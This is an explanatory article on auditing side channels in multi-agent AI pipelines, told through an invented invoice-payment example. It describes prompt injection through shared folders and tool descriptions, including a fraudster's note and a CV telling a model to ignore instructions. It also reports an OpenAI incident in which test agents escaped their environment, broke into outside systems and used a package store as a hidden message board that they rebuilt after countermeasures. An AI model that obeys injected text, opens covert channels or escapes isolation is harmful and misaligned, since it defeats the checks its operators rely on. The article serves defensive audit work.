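# Side channels in agent pipelines: how shared tools, orchestrators and memory bypass the intended flow, and how to audit them

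## Agents, pipelines and the paths a diagram leaves out

A multi-agent system consists of several programs, each running a language model, that divide a task between them. Designers usually draw it as boxes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one agent hands its work to the next. In operation, the agents often also share folders, accounts, caches and databases. One agent may pick up what another leaves there, even if no arrow joins them. These paths are side channels, and they can make it easy to bypass a step that looks unavoidable in the diagram. Finding them takes some knowledge of how agents work and what they share.

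### Agents, tools and orchestrators

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop, on its own initiative. The model receives text and replies with text. Some replies are tool calls, requests in a fixed format that name a tool and its inputs, such as "read file" and the file's location. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

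A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. It normally holds standing instructions from the developer, the task, a record of the agent's earlier steps and the results of its tool calls. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. One agent can therefore influence another's choices only by changing the other's context, so an auditor has to ask how text gets into it.

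One reason to give agents a memory store is that their contexts have a maximum size. Agents write information to the store and later read it back into their contexts, during the same run or a later one. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent saves its plan to memory because the software truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could remove the plan.

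The orchestrator decides which agent runs next and with what input. It may be a plain program or an agent itself. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) describe both sorts in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. In a round-robin system, the agents take turns in an order the developer set in advance. In a system with a central orchestrator, one agent reads the others' reports and uses them to pick which agent runs next. In every arrangement they studied, each agent could also see part of the history of what the others had done, which most diagrams don't show.

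The declared graph consists of the agents and connections stated in the design or configuration. It tends to omit everything that is not an agent. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) separates agents, which make decisions, from the artifacts they use, and divides artifacts into tools for performing actions and resources for accessing and sharing information. A diagram that shows only agents leaves out resources, even though they exist partly to share information. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) lists seven points at which information leaves an agent's private context: the final answer to the user, messages to other agents, the inputs of a tool call, the result of a tool call, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and the files or other products that the system makes. Of these, only the messages to other agents would normally appear as arrows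 in the diagram.

### An invoice pipeline with one rule

Take an invented company that pays its suppliers with four agents. The Reader opens each incoming invoice and extracts the supplier, the order number and the amount. The Matcher finds the purchase order that the invoice belongs to. The Checker compares the two, confirms that the supplier is on the approved list, and approves or refuses. The Payer instructs the bank. The drawing has three arrows:

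Reader → Matcher → Checker → Payer

The company's one rule is that nothing from the Reader may reach the Payer except through the Checker, because the Reader handles outside text, which anyone can write, and the Payer can move money. According to the diagram, the rule holds automatically, since the only arrow into the Payer starts at the Checker.

The pipeline might also have a folder that all four agents can read and write, so that they don't have to copy whole invoices from message to message. Invoice 4471 arrives, for €8,200. In a note inserted below the total, a fraudster claims that the supplier's bank details have changed and asks for payment to the account given there.

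The Reader saves the full text of the invoice in the folder and sends the Matcher the three extracted fields. The Matcher finds the order. The Checker sees a known supplier and an amount that agrees with the order, and approves. The Payer receives an instruction to pay invoice 4471, looks in the folder for the payment reference, and reads the whole file, including the note. It then sends €8,200 to the new account.

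Every message along the three arrows was in order, and the Checker made no mistake about anything it saw. But the note went directly from the Reader to the Payer through the folder. The effective graph includes that connection because it consists of the declared graph plus every connection that shared resources make possible. A folder open to four agents lets each of them pass text to the other three, which makes twelve possible connections where the diagram showed three.

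The folder is a reasonable design, and Anthropic's engineers recommend something very like it. They suggest that subordinate agents write their results to a file system and pass the coordinator a short reference, so that outputs "can bypass the main coordinator". This loses less information than repeating everything at each stage, and it saves tokens. In a research system the coordinator mostly delegates and summarises, so bypassing it does little harm. But the invoice company put its Checker in the middle to stop things, so the same pattern removes that protection.

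Forbidding messages would not help either. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each person has an assistant agent with a private workspace and private memory, and the agents never communicate, but their users' documents still connect them. If Alice's agent reads a report and writes a handoff note, and Bob's agent reads the note, there is a path from the report to Bob's agent. The formal design in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives agents no means of sending or receiving messages, but one indirect flow remains. If the system accepts one agent's proposed change to a field that a second agent also reads, the second agent will see the new value the next time it runs. Every such change has to go through a central component that decides whether to commit it, a check that the invoice folder lacks.

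### How a note becomes an instruction

A conventional payments program could have read the same file safely. It would take the reference from its proper field and either ignore the note or store it as text, because its instructions are in its code and the note is only data. Engineers distinguish the control path, which carries the commands that determine what a system does, from the data path, which carries the material it works on.

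Systems that mix data and commands have long had security problems. The security writer Bruce Schneier gives the standard example in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). In the 1960s, the American telephone network sent its switching commands along the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, uses the telephone term for the old arrangement, in-band signalling, and treats language models as a new variation on the same problem.

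Ordinary software has a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models probably cannot have a fix of this kind. A model receives instructions and material as one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it, with no built-in boundary between them. The article's example is a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. A prompt injection is text that an agent was supposed to process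 but treats as an instruction instead, like the politely worded note on invoice 4471.

Schneier says the telephone remedy does not carry over because people want the material a model reads to affect what it does. An assistant that ignored an email's content could not answer it. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritize their standing instructions and by marking outside text as data, but neither measure enforces a boundary. Schneier expects that someone will eventually find a way to separate the two paths, while David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem and advises designers to limit what a deceived agent can do.

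An agent may act on any text it reads from a shared resource, though it may not. A good model in the Payer's place might well question a change of bank details. But the company built a Checker as its safeguard and did not intend to rely on the Payer's judgment.

Shared data can also steer conventional programs. If the Payer were a simple script that paid whenever a file called "approved" appeared in the folder, any program able to create that file could trigger a payment. But the programmer chose that one file and can protect it. An agent has no fixed set of trigger files, because any file it opens might contain a sentence that changes its behaviour. An auditor therefore has to treat an agent's read access to a shared folder as a possible control path, even when everybody thinks of the folder as storage.

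Two features of multi-agent systems make this worse. First, agents have different privileges. A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The Payer, with its access to the bank, fits this description. Second, agents exchange a lot of text about the work itself. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata such as status reports, error messages and progress updates, which an orchestrator uses to decide what happens next. A false error message can redirect a system even when its outputs are sound. In the invoice folder, a note that the Checker has already cleared a payment would be metadata, and any of the four agents could write it.

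### Confinement, covert channels and side channels

Computer scientists were thinking about unintended paths decades before there were agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else. Lampson called the difficulty of ensuring that the program does not pass the data to its owner the confinement problem, and listed ways the program might leak. It could write the data to a file that the program's owner can read or, less obviously, encode the data in the bill for its services. On a system that does not let one program read a file while another is writing it, the program could send ones and zeros by opening and closing a file that another program keeps trying to open. It could also vary its load on the machine, and another program could read the signal in the slowdown.

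Lampson used "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", of which the load on the machine is the clearest case, and put files and other storage in a separate category. Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists came to apply the word to both storage and timing channels. Millen first encountered the problem in a secure operating system where a process with high clearance could signal to one with lower clearance by using up the disk quota. This was possible even though every permission was correct and Millen had just proved mathematically that the system satisfied the standard model of access control.

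Current official definitions distinguish covert channels from side channels largely by whether the leak is intended. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *covert channel* requires two cooperating parties who transfer information against the system's policy while staying within their access rights. In a *side channel*, an attacker infers a secret from incidental effects of a running program, such as its execution time, memory use or power consumption. Agents can have side channels in this strict sense too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists leakage through the processor cache when agents in separate containers (isolated software environments) run on one physical machine.

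The invoice folder fits neither definition well. As with a covert channel, both agents are authorized to use it, but they are not cooperating to get around a restriction. The Reader files a document and the Payer looks something up. It also differs from a side channel because no one measures timing or power. The closest official term is NIST's *covert storage channel*, in which one party signals to another by writing to a storage location that the other later reads, but "signals" suggests a purpose that the Reader does not have.

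For agent pipelines, it is more useful to define "side channel" more broadly, as any path between agents that runs through a shared resource and is missing from the declared graph, whether or not anyone means to use it. A shared resource is anything that one agent can change and another can observe. A side channel is also a bypass if it lets information reach an agent without passing through a step that the design requires. The folder's path from Reader to Payer is a bypass. The folder also gives Payer a side channel back to Reader, but that path doesn't break any of the company's rules.

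These paths differ from the classical ones in capacity as well as intent. Millen recalls that American guidelines of the 1980s rated a leak of 100 bits per second as high. An agent that opens a shared file takes in the whole document at once, in plain language. Storage channels are also the easier kind to deal with. Lampson thought fairly straightforward techniques would block them, and that the main difficulty was identifying all the kinds of storage in the system. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An auditor may be able to list an agent pipeline's folders, caches and memory stores, but is much less likely to list every effect that one agent's workload has on another's.

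### Whether a path exists, whether agents use it, whether it does harm

People who argue about side channels are often answering different questions. If one person points out that the Payer can read the Reader's files and a colleague replies that nothing has ever gone wrong, both may be right, because the first is describing what the infrastructure allows and the second is describing what has happened so far.

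If the Reader can write to the folder and the Payer can read it, there is a possible path between them, and an auditor can establish this from the permissions without running a single invoice. A used path is one along which an agent has read what another wrote, and to show that, an auditor needs a record of who wrote each item and who read it. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) make the same point about declared connections in *MESA*, a method for ranking the connections in a multi-agent system by how much damage each could do. They note that the configuration specifies which communications are possible, but only a run shows which of them the result depends on. Their graph covers messages between agents, so a path through the folder would have to be added before their method could rank it. Agents may also use a path that nobody mentioned to them. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in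 *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, found agents reading each other's entries in a shared store although no prompt had mentioned that other agents existed.

Deciding whether a path caused harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose the note on invoice 4471 had come from the real supplier and offered a discount for payment within ten days, and the Payer had paid early. The company's rule would have failed in the same way, but the company would have saved money. An agent may also read information through a path without changing what it does. In one run that Abrahamsson and colleagues traced step by step, an agent read a number another agent had stored, judged it incorrect for its own task, and submitted its own correct answer.

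Li and colleagues further divide the question of harm into criticality and exposure. A connection's criticality is how bad the consequences would be if it carried harmful content, and its exposure is whether a particular attacker could get content onto it. The invoice folder scores high on both, since any outsider who sends an invoice can put text in it and the Payer acts on what it finds there. If the Payer opened the folder only when a payment reference was missing, months of logs might show no use of the path, but its criticality and exposure would be the same.

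## How shared resources accumulate as a system grows

Suppose the company closes the folder after losing €8,200 on invoice 4471. Each of the four agents now has its own account, the agents exchange only messages along the three arrows, and the system deletes everything when a run ends. The drawing is accurate for a while, but over the following year engineers make five changes, all for sensible reasons, that give the Reader more ways to reach the Payer than it had through the folder.

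### Five changes in one year

The agents get company data through a tool server, a program that offers tools to any agent that connects to it. In March the procurement team connects three agents of its own, because the server already has the supplier lookup they need. The team also adds a tool for attaching remarks to a supplier's record. Every connected agent gets the full list of tools, so the Reader can now attach remarks too, and the Payer reads them whenever it looks up a supplier. Procurement's agents, which read suppliers' emails, can also reach the Payer this way. Neither team reviews these new paths, because procurement's reviewers examine only their own agents and the invoice team, having changed nothing, doesn't hold a review.

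As agents are added, the possible connections through a shared record multiply much faster than the arrows on a diagram. Seven agents that can all read and write the same record have 7 × 6 = 42 possible one-way connections. An eighth agent adds 14 more, though it might add only one arrow to the diagram. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a similar problem with approval screens. When a chain of tool calls crosses from one agent to another, each agent's screen shows only part of the chain. The paper is a list of threats compiled with the help of generative AI and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the two teams' reviews divide the system in the same way.

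Even a tool's description can carry text between agents. Anthropic built an agent that tries out a flawed tool and then rewrites its description. The new description let later agents finish their tasks in 40% less time.

The supplier database is slow, so in May an engineer puts a cache in front of the tool server. The cache stores the result of each tool call and returns it if any agent makes the same call again. One of the tools opens original invoices from a mailbox that the Payer's account cannot access. But the Reader opens every invoice first, so when the Payer makes the same call, the cache returns the text without contacting the mailbox, which would have refused the request. Everyone treats the cache as a performance change. The engineer tests it by comparing answers with and without it, from an account that has access to everything, and the answers match.

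In July, one agent's password expires and invoices pile up for a day. An administrator replaces the four agents' accounts with one service account (a login for software rather than a person), which needs every permission that any of the agents had. The Reader can now edit the bank's list of saved payees, which the Payer uses to address payments. The annual access review doesn't catch this, because the reviewers check whether someone approved each permission, and someone did, for at least one agent. Going from four accounts to one even looks like an improvement. The logs also become less useful, because every agent's actions now appear under the same name.

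Agents can also lose their separate identities in a less obvious way, by sharing an ID. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2943* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems. One component stores each agent's context under the agent's ID, so context can leak between agents with the same ID. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity. Two teams could cause such a leak without knowing about each other if each gave an agent the ID "reader".

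By September the Matcher has asked staff the same questions about suppliers' order numbers dozens of times, so the team switches on the memory feature of its framework, CrewAI. According to the documentation page *Memory*, CrewAI extracts separate facts from an agent's output after each task and stores them, then inserts relevant facts into the agent's prompt before each task. A sentence from one of the Reader's invoices can therefore turn up in the Payer's prompt weeks later, while the Payer is handling a different invoice, without either agent calling a tool. The team changed one setting and added no agent, tool or permission. Its tests could not reveal the new path because they all start with an empty memory.

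Old notes fade slowly. With its default settings, CrewAI ranks stored facts by this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 30) + 0.2 × importance

Similarity and importance both range from 0 to 1. A note about a supplier's bank details, with a similarity of 0.8 to the current task and an importance of 0.5, scores 0.80 on the day an agent produces it, 0.65 after a month and about 0.50 after a year. After a year it would still rank above a new note with the same importance but a similarity of 0.1, which scores 0.45.

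The last change comes in November, after the bank rejects several payments because suppliers have closed their old accounts. The orchestrator used to stop and alert the staff when this happened. An engineer adds a retry route in which the orchestrator gets the account number printed on the invoice from the Reader, passes it to the Payer and resumes from there. The engineer sees no reason to rerun the Checker, which has already approved the invoice. The Payer now accepts an account number from outside text that nobody has checked, which is how the company lost money on invoice 4471. The drawing and the tests cover only successful payments, so neither includes the retry route.

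Resuming a run partway through is normal practice. Anthropic built its research system to resume from the point of an error because starting again is expensive and frustrates users. In CrewAI, a resumed run does not repeat completed tasks, according to the *Crews* page of its documentation. This works well if nothing the completed tasks relied on has changed. But the invoice company's retry route replaces the account number after the check and keeps the old approval.

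None of the five changes added an arrow to the drawing, so if the company requires a security review only when the drawing changes, it will review none of them.

### What frameworks share by default

Some paths exist from the first day because the framework supplies them. Li and colleagues note that in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, an operator can read the connections between agents in the configuration. The defaults are harder to see because they apply when the configuration doesn't mention them.

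The most common shared resource is a state object, a set of named values that the steps of a workflow read and update. According to LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, most LangGraph workflows have a single state for all their nodes (a node is one step, often an agent). A node can write to any value in the state, including values outside its declared input. Developers can restrict what a node reads by giving it a narrower input schema, which hides the other values from it, according to the independent reference *StateGraph*. The input schema could keep the invoice text away from the Payer, but it would not stop the Reader from writing to the value that holds the Checker's verdict.

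Whether that matters depends on the order of the steps. By default, LangGraph's state keeps the last value a node wrote to each field. In a normal run, the Checker comes after the Reader, so its verdict replaces anything the Reader wrote there. On the November retry route, the Reader runs after the Checker, so anything it writes there replaces the verdict.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also has a shared state, which Google Cloud compares to a digital whiteboard. In a sequential ADK pipeline, agents pass on their work mainly by saving results in this state for later agents to read. The state would therefore carry the intended handoff from Reader to Matcher, but it could also serve as a side channel from Reader to Payer, because the Reader's result is still there when the Payer runs. Agents that run in parallel share the state too, even though ADK gives each a separate branch for its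 history. The model sees a value only if an instruction or tool brings it into the context, but one careless placeholder in the Payer's instructions would be enough to do that. In CrewAI, this can happen without such a mistake, because the framework itself puts stored facts from memory into the prompt.

A group chat shares even more, because every participant receives every message, regardless of whose turn it is to answer. Even if the invoice agents spoke strictly in the order Reader, Matcher, Checker, Payer, the Payer would have read the Reader's message before the Checker replied to it. LangGraph has a ready-made version of this arrangement, in which the state is a single list of messages that each node adds to.

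Frameworks also differ in who chooses the next agent. In ADK, an agent can hand over control by calling a transfer function with another agent's name, and this is on by default for agents with sub-agents. According to *Transfer Control*, an independent guide to ADK, an agent can by default transfer to its parent, siblings and children. If the four invoice agents were siblings under one coordinator, the Reader could hand over directly to the Payer.

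ADK has a setting that forbids transfers between sibling agents, but in December 2025 a developer, AriYusa (2025), reported that it only changed the instructions in the agent's prompt. The software still carried out the transfer if the agent worked out a sibling's name from the conversation. An auditor who read only the configuration would therefore have recorded this path as closed. AriYusa proposed a check in the code to raise an error instead, and Google's maintainers were still reviewing it on 20 January 2026.

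LangGraph has a similar problem because when a node returns a command naming the next node, the command adds a route without removing the fixed ones. Suppose the Checker refuses an invoice by sending it back to the Reader, but the developer has left the original route from Checker to Payer in the code. LangChain warns that both routes can run, so the Payer could receive the refused invoice. A diagram generated from the code may not help, because LangGraph draws these extra routes from the developer's annotations, and at least one of the settings for them has no effect on what the program does, according to *StateGraph*.

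CrewAI keeps its memory in a subfolder of the project by default, and the files remain there after the run. Two groups of agents started from the same project folder with default settings would therefore share one store. They can also change each other's notes, because when a new fact closely resembles a stored one, CrewAI uses a language model to decide whether to keep, update or delete the stored one. Output from the Reader could therefore alter a fact that came from the Checker.

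| Framework and date of documentation | What agents share by default | Who picks the next agent | How a developer can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, from LangChain, November 2026 (covers version 1.1.4) | Usually one state object, which every node can write to | Fixed routes, a routing function, or the node itself | Input schemas limit reading, but not writing |
| CrewAI, memory page of May 2026; crews page for version 1.15.20 | A cache of tool results and any knowledge sources attached to the whole crew; with memory on, one memory store | The order of the task list, or a manager agent if the developer chooses one | Separate memory for an agent, limited or read-only views, cache off |
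| Google's ADK, April 2026 | One session state, including for parallel agents | A fixed workflow, or an agent through a transfer | Two settings that forbid transfers to the parent or to siblings |

Frameworks change quickly, so a team that updates its framework every month can gain or lose a path for information without changing its own code. According to Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026), CrewAI went from version 1.15.29 to version 1.15.45 between 23 October and 24 November 2026. Version 1.15.29 fixed a bug that had made memories marked as private visible to every search if they had no recorded source. A version released on 19 November let agents save files as shareable artifacts, which are a new kind of shared resource.

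### Why engineers build direct paths on purpose

Some of the most experienced builders of agents recommend these paths for good reasons, so it would be wrong to treat them all as negligence.

Anthropic prefers shared files to passing results through a lead agent, which it compares to the children's game of telephone. A lead agent that receives a long report will usually shorten it, and it has to choose what to cut before the next agent's needs are clear. If it copies everything instead, token use rises quickly. Suppose five agents each write a 10,000-token report and a sixth agent needs all of them. If the reports go through the lead agent, it reads 50,000 tokens and writes them out again, and then the sixth agent reads them, for a total of 150,000. With shared files, the total is the 50,000 tokens the sixth agent reads plus a few hundred for the file references.

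Savings on this scale matter because Anthropic found that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. They can be worth the money. On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent with subordinates did 90.2% better than a single agent. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the file system, so this result doesn't show how much the direct path contributed. Anthropic recommends the direct path only for certain kinds of output, especially structured ones such as code, reports and charts.

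When agents pass file references instead of text, the coordinator can pass material on without reading it. A coordinator that receives only "the report is in file 12" cannot notice that the report contradicts itself or contains an instruction to the next agent. Even if the coordinator opens the file, someone may edit it later without changing the reference, so the next agent may read a different version from the one the coordinator approved.

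Yan (2025), of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, makes a more radical argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, that agents should share their full traces, the complete records of what they have read and done. He imagines a system that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. A lead agent gives one subordinate the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them. Sending both subordinates the original request would not be enough, because in a real project its meaning also depends on earlier conversation and on what the lead agent found while planning.

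Even then the bird and the background may come out in different styles, because two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices. Each action contains decisions that nobody wrote down, and these can conflict. In Yan's ideal, "every action would just see everything else". The simplest way to approach this is for one agent to do all the work in sequence, which Yan recommends for most purposes.

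Yan supports the argument with examples and with the company's experience. In one example, many coding tools in 2024 had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model carry it out. The small model often made the wrong change because the description was slightly ambiguous, even though there was only one handoff and no attacker. Developers have since moved towards having one model do both steps.

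Sharing more may even improve security. The Checker approved invoice 4471 because it saw only three extracted fields. If it had seen the whole invoice, it might have noticed the request to change the bank details. A strict sequence protects the Payer from the Reader's text, but it also means the Checker depends on what the Reader extracts.

However, full sharing across the whole pipeline would defeat the company's rule. The Reader's trace includes the text of every invoice, so the Payer would read the fraudster's note. If the company took Yan's simplest option, one agent would read invoices, approve them and send the money, and it would make the Checker's decision in a context that already contained the fraudster's text.

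Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) still advised sharing as much context as possible, but described an exception for checkers, a code reviewer that works best when it has shared no context with the coding agent beforehand. On changes written by Devin, this reviewer finds two bugs on average, about 58% of them severe. It reads the code without knowing what the coding agent was trying to do, so it can question choices that the coding agent took for granted, including a user's request for something insecure. It also has much less to read, which helps because models tend to make worse decisions as their contexts get longer. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that did share context, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The reviewer was also looking for mistakes in code, and the result might be different for deliberate fraud.

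Still, the finding suggests a way to reconcile the two aims. Cognition's reviewer looks at the code itself and works out any background it needs, rather than relying on the coding agent's summary. A Checker built the same way would read the original invoice instead of the Reader's notes or reasoning about it. It would see everything the fraudster wrote, and the Reader couldn't explain any of it away.

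Yan also advises letting only one agent make changes while the others contribute advice, and says that most working multi-agent systems limit their subordinate agents to reading, such as searching the web. This prevents conflicting edits, but the advice still enters the context of the agent that acts. In the invoice pipeline, the Reader changes nothing in the outside world, yet it is the agent the company most needs to protect the Payer from.

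## Shared tools, credentials and caches

An agent limited to reading can still write some data, because many lookup tools keep a record of the lookup. A search tool may save recent searches, a browser keeps cookies, and a download cache stores a file the first time anyone asks for it. An agent that uses the same tool later may see some of this data. If the invoice company gave the Reader only lookup tools, it would close fewer paths than it expected.

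### Tools that store something

A tool connects the Reader to the Payer if the Reader can change something behind it, the change lasts until the Payer uses the tool, and the change affects the result the Payer gets. The two agents don't have to use the same function. For example, the Reader might save the contact details from each invoice with a tool called "save contact". Three weeks later, the Payer looks up where to send a payment notice, and the lookup returns the saved contact with a comment about new bank details. Different reviewers approved the two tools, and both tools work correctly. To see the path, a reviewer has to know that they use the same table.

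The company's habit of deleting everything at the end of a run doesn't help here, because the remark is in the supplier database, which is meant to keep such things. Calendars, ticket systems, draft emails and the bank's list of payees are also useful because they outlast the task that filled them.

The Payer also has to come across what the Reader left, which some tools make much more likely than others. The Payer is unlikely to find the Reader's text in a document store that returns a file only when given its exact name. A store with a search function may return the text simply because it resembles the Payer's question.

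### One credential for many agents

A credential, such as a password or an access token (a long random string), shows a service which account a program is using. The service applies that account's permissions and usually has no other way to identify the caller. Since the invoice company merged its four accounts in July, the Reader and the Payer have used the same login at the bank. The bank can apply rules only to the account, so it could not enforce a rule that only the Payer may edit saved payees.

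The bank's log has the same limitation. It might show that the service account added a payee at 14:02:07. The company could compare that time with its own records of what each agent was doing, which works if only one agent was running. But if the pipeline was handling 40 invoices at once, several agents may have contacted the bank in that second. The auditor then can't tell which of them added the payee, so can't show that anything passed from the Reader to the Payer.

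Agents that share a login may also see what the others left in a service, because services use accounts to decide what to keep separate. Drafts, recent files, saved searches and usage limits typically belong to an account, so even a service that carefully separates its customers will treat four agents with one login as one customer. Testing the service with two different accounts would not reveal the problem, because the separation between accounts works correctly.

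### A package cache at OpenAI

OpenAI's environment for training and testing models had both a shared store and a shared credential. In July 2026, agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped that environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also says that agents it meant to keep apart had started leaving each other notes two months earlier.

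Each run had its own container. The agents in many of these runs needed software packages, and OpenAI didn't want the containers to download them directly from the public internet. It therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes packages, and gave many of the runs the same credential for it. This reduced the agents' contact with the outside world, but it also let them read and write the same store, a connection that a diagram of the isolated runs wouldn't show.

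On 12 May, an agent that couldn't obtain a file it needed left a request for it in Artifactory. The next day, other agents began to find such notes, and then wrote their own. They wrote them using the credential OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. This didn't require exploiting any vulnerability, so an auditor looking only for security flaws would have had nothing to report at this stage.

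Around 26 May, one internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using what the report calls the message board. On 27 June, people responding to a security alert also recognised that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI therefore had evidence for weeks that agents were using this path, but the people who saw it didn't treat communication between separate runs as an incident in itself.

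On 5 and 6 July, after Artifactory had failed under heavy use, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. By 8 July, agents were leaving notes in it again, this time in folder names instead of in files. Removing the credential had changed how Artifactory identified the agents, but they could still reach it and change something other agents could see. Lampson warned that the hard part is identifying all the kinds of storage, and few people would list a folder's name as a place to store text. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and blocked the runs' access to Artifactory. It later removed the service from that environment.

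The invoice agents might never do anything like this. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was absent. Some of the test tasks may also have been impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for help. But in training runs, OpenAI also found agents writing to shared systems to store notes for themselves or to try out a service, and other agents that found this text sometimes inferred that they were not alone. An ordinary business agent that saves notes for itself could open a channel to other agents in the same way.

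### Tools from several suppliers in one context

Besides passing text through places where tools store it, agents can receive text from the tools themselves, since every tool comes with a description and returns a result. Few companies write all their own tools. The invoice company might use its own supplier database, a currency converter from one outside firm and an address checker from another.

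The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent use all of these without special code for each. MCP is now very common, and its main software libraries had nearly half a billion downloads a month when the project released the current version on 28 July (Model Context Protocol project, 2026).

MCP divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model. The servers provide the tools, and the currency converter would be one of these servers. For each server, the host creates a client, which communicates only with that server. The host requests a list of tools from every server, with each tool's name, description and required inputs, and puts these lists into the model's context. It also sends each tool call to the right server.

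According to the MCP architecture documentation, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This separates the servers as programs, so the currency converter can't query the supplier database, for example. But the host brings everything together for the model, so the Payer reads the converter's description alongside the database's when it decides what to do. The Payer can also copy data from the database into a request to the converter. In both cases the model carries the information across, so neither server has to break the separation.

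One supplier's text can affect how an agent uses another supplier's tool. *AgentX* (2025) gives a harmless example from experiments on agent workflows. To get models to use a web page fetching tool more, the researchers added a sentence to its description telling the model to use it after Google's search tool when it needed more detail from a page. The researchers intended this effect, but a supplier could add a similar sentence to its own tool's description without asking anyone.

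Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Les Dissonances*, studied what happens if the supplier is malicious. They presented the work in February 2026 at NDSS, a conference on network security. They define an agent's control flow as the order in which it executes individual tools while performing a task. In a conventional program, the programmer sets this order in code. For an agent, they model each step as a choice:

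tools chosen = select(current context, all tool descriptions)

The results of the chosen tools then affect the next choice. Because the agent chooses based on all the descriptions, changing one tool's description can alter how the agent uses the others, even before it has called that tool.

The researchers built a scanner called Chord to test how easily this happens with real tools. For each target tool, Chord uses a language model to write a test tool that appears useful alongside it. Chord then gives an agent both tools and a series of ordinary tasks that call for the target, and checks whether the agent also runs the test tool immediately before or after the target. If so, Chord checks whether the test tool can obtain information from the target's work and whether it can alter the target's inputs or outputs.

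The researchers ran Chord on 66 tools, 37 from LangChain and 29 from LlamaIndex, another framework. The test tool inserted itself into the agent's control flow for 50 of them, or about 75% (73% for LangChain and 79% for LlamaIndex). It could obtain information in 48 cases and alter it in 45. The researchers confirmed the results by hand and found the existing defences they tried ineffective.

A tool counted as susceptible if the insertion worked in at least one of five rounds, and Chord could revise an unsuccessful test tool and try again. This is a lenient threshold, but for the median susceptible tool in each framework, the agent ran the test tool before the target in every round. A bigger limitation is that the researchers started with 281 tools and kept those they could set up easily and without paying, so the 75% may not hold for tools in general. The tests also used GPT-4o, a model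 from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

The 75% figure reflects a weakness in how the agent chose between tools, not programming errors that the tools' makers could fix. An attacker needed a malicious tool in the same collection to exploit it. That is plausible because LangChain's documentation recommends importing related tools as a set, and volunteers write many of the tools. A team that imports a set for one tool also gets the descriptions of all the others. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analysing MCP's security, supports the main finding. In its experiments, the most effective misleading description made agents replace the original tool with a different one more than 80% of the time.

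For the invoice company, this creates a path that starts outside the pipeline. If all four agents connect to the currency converter, its supplier can put a sentence into all four contexts by editing one tool description. The sentence reaches the Payer without going through the Checker. The company's review may also miss it, because an MCP server can change its list of tools at any time. Some frameworks also let agents call one another as tools. If the company set up its agents this way, the order of tool calls would be the order of the pipeline, and a misleading description could affect whether the Checker runs at all.

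#### Trouble without an attacker

Tools can also interfere with each other by accident. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) describes how tools or agents that are reasonable on their own can make a system less effective when combined. Its example is Magentic-One, Microsoft's multi-agent system, in which one agent browses the web and another uses the command line. Adding a third agent with tools for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gives the system three ways to do the same job. If the browsing agent switches to another version of the code on the website, the version on the command line stays the same. The agents may then work on different versions while acting as if they shared one. This is the reverse of a side channel, and it is just as hard to see in a diagram.

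Tools that share a name cause more dangerous confusion. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) tested the code editor Cursor with two servers that offered tools of the same name. Cursor always ran the tool that came first in its list, whichever one the model had chosen. In the invoice pipeline, the Payer might call "get_supplier" from the company's database and get a result from the address checker's tool of the same name. A log of the model's choices would show the right tool, so an auditor would also need a record of which server responded.

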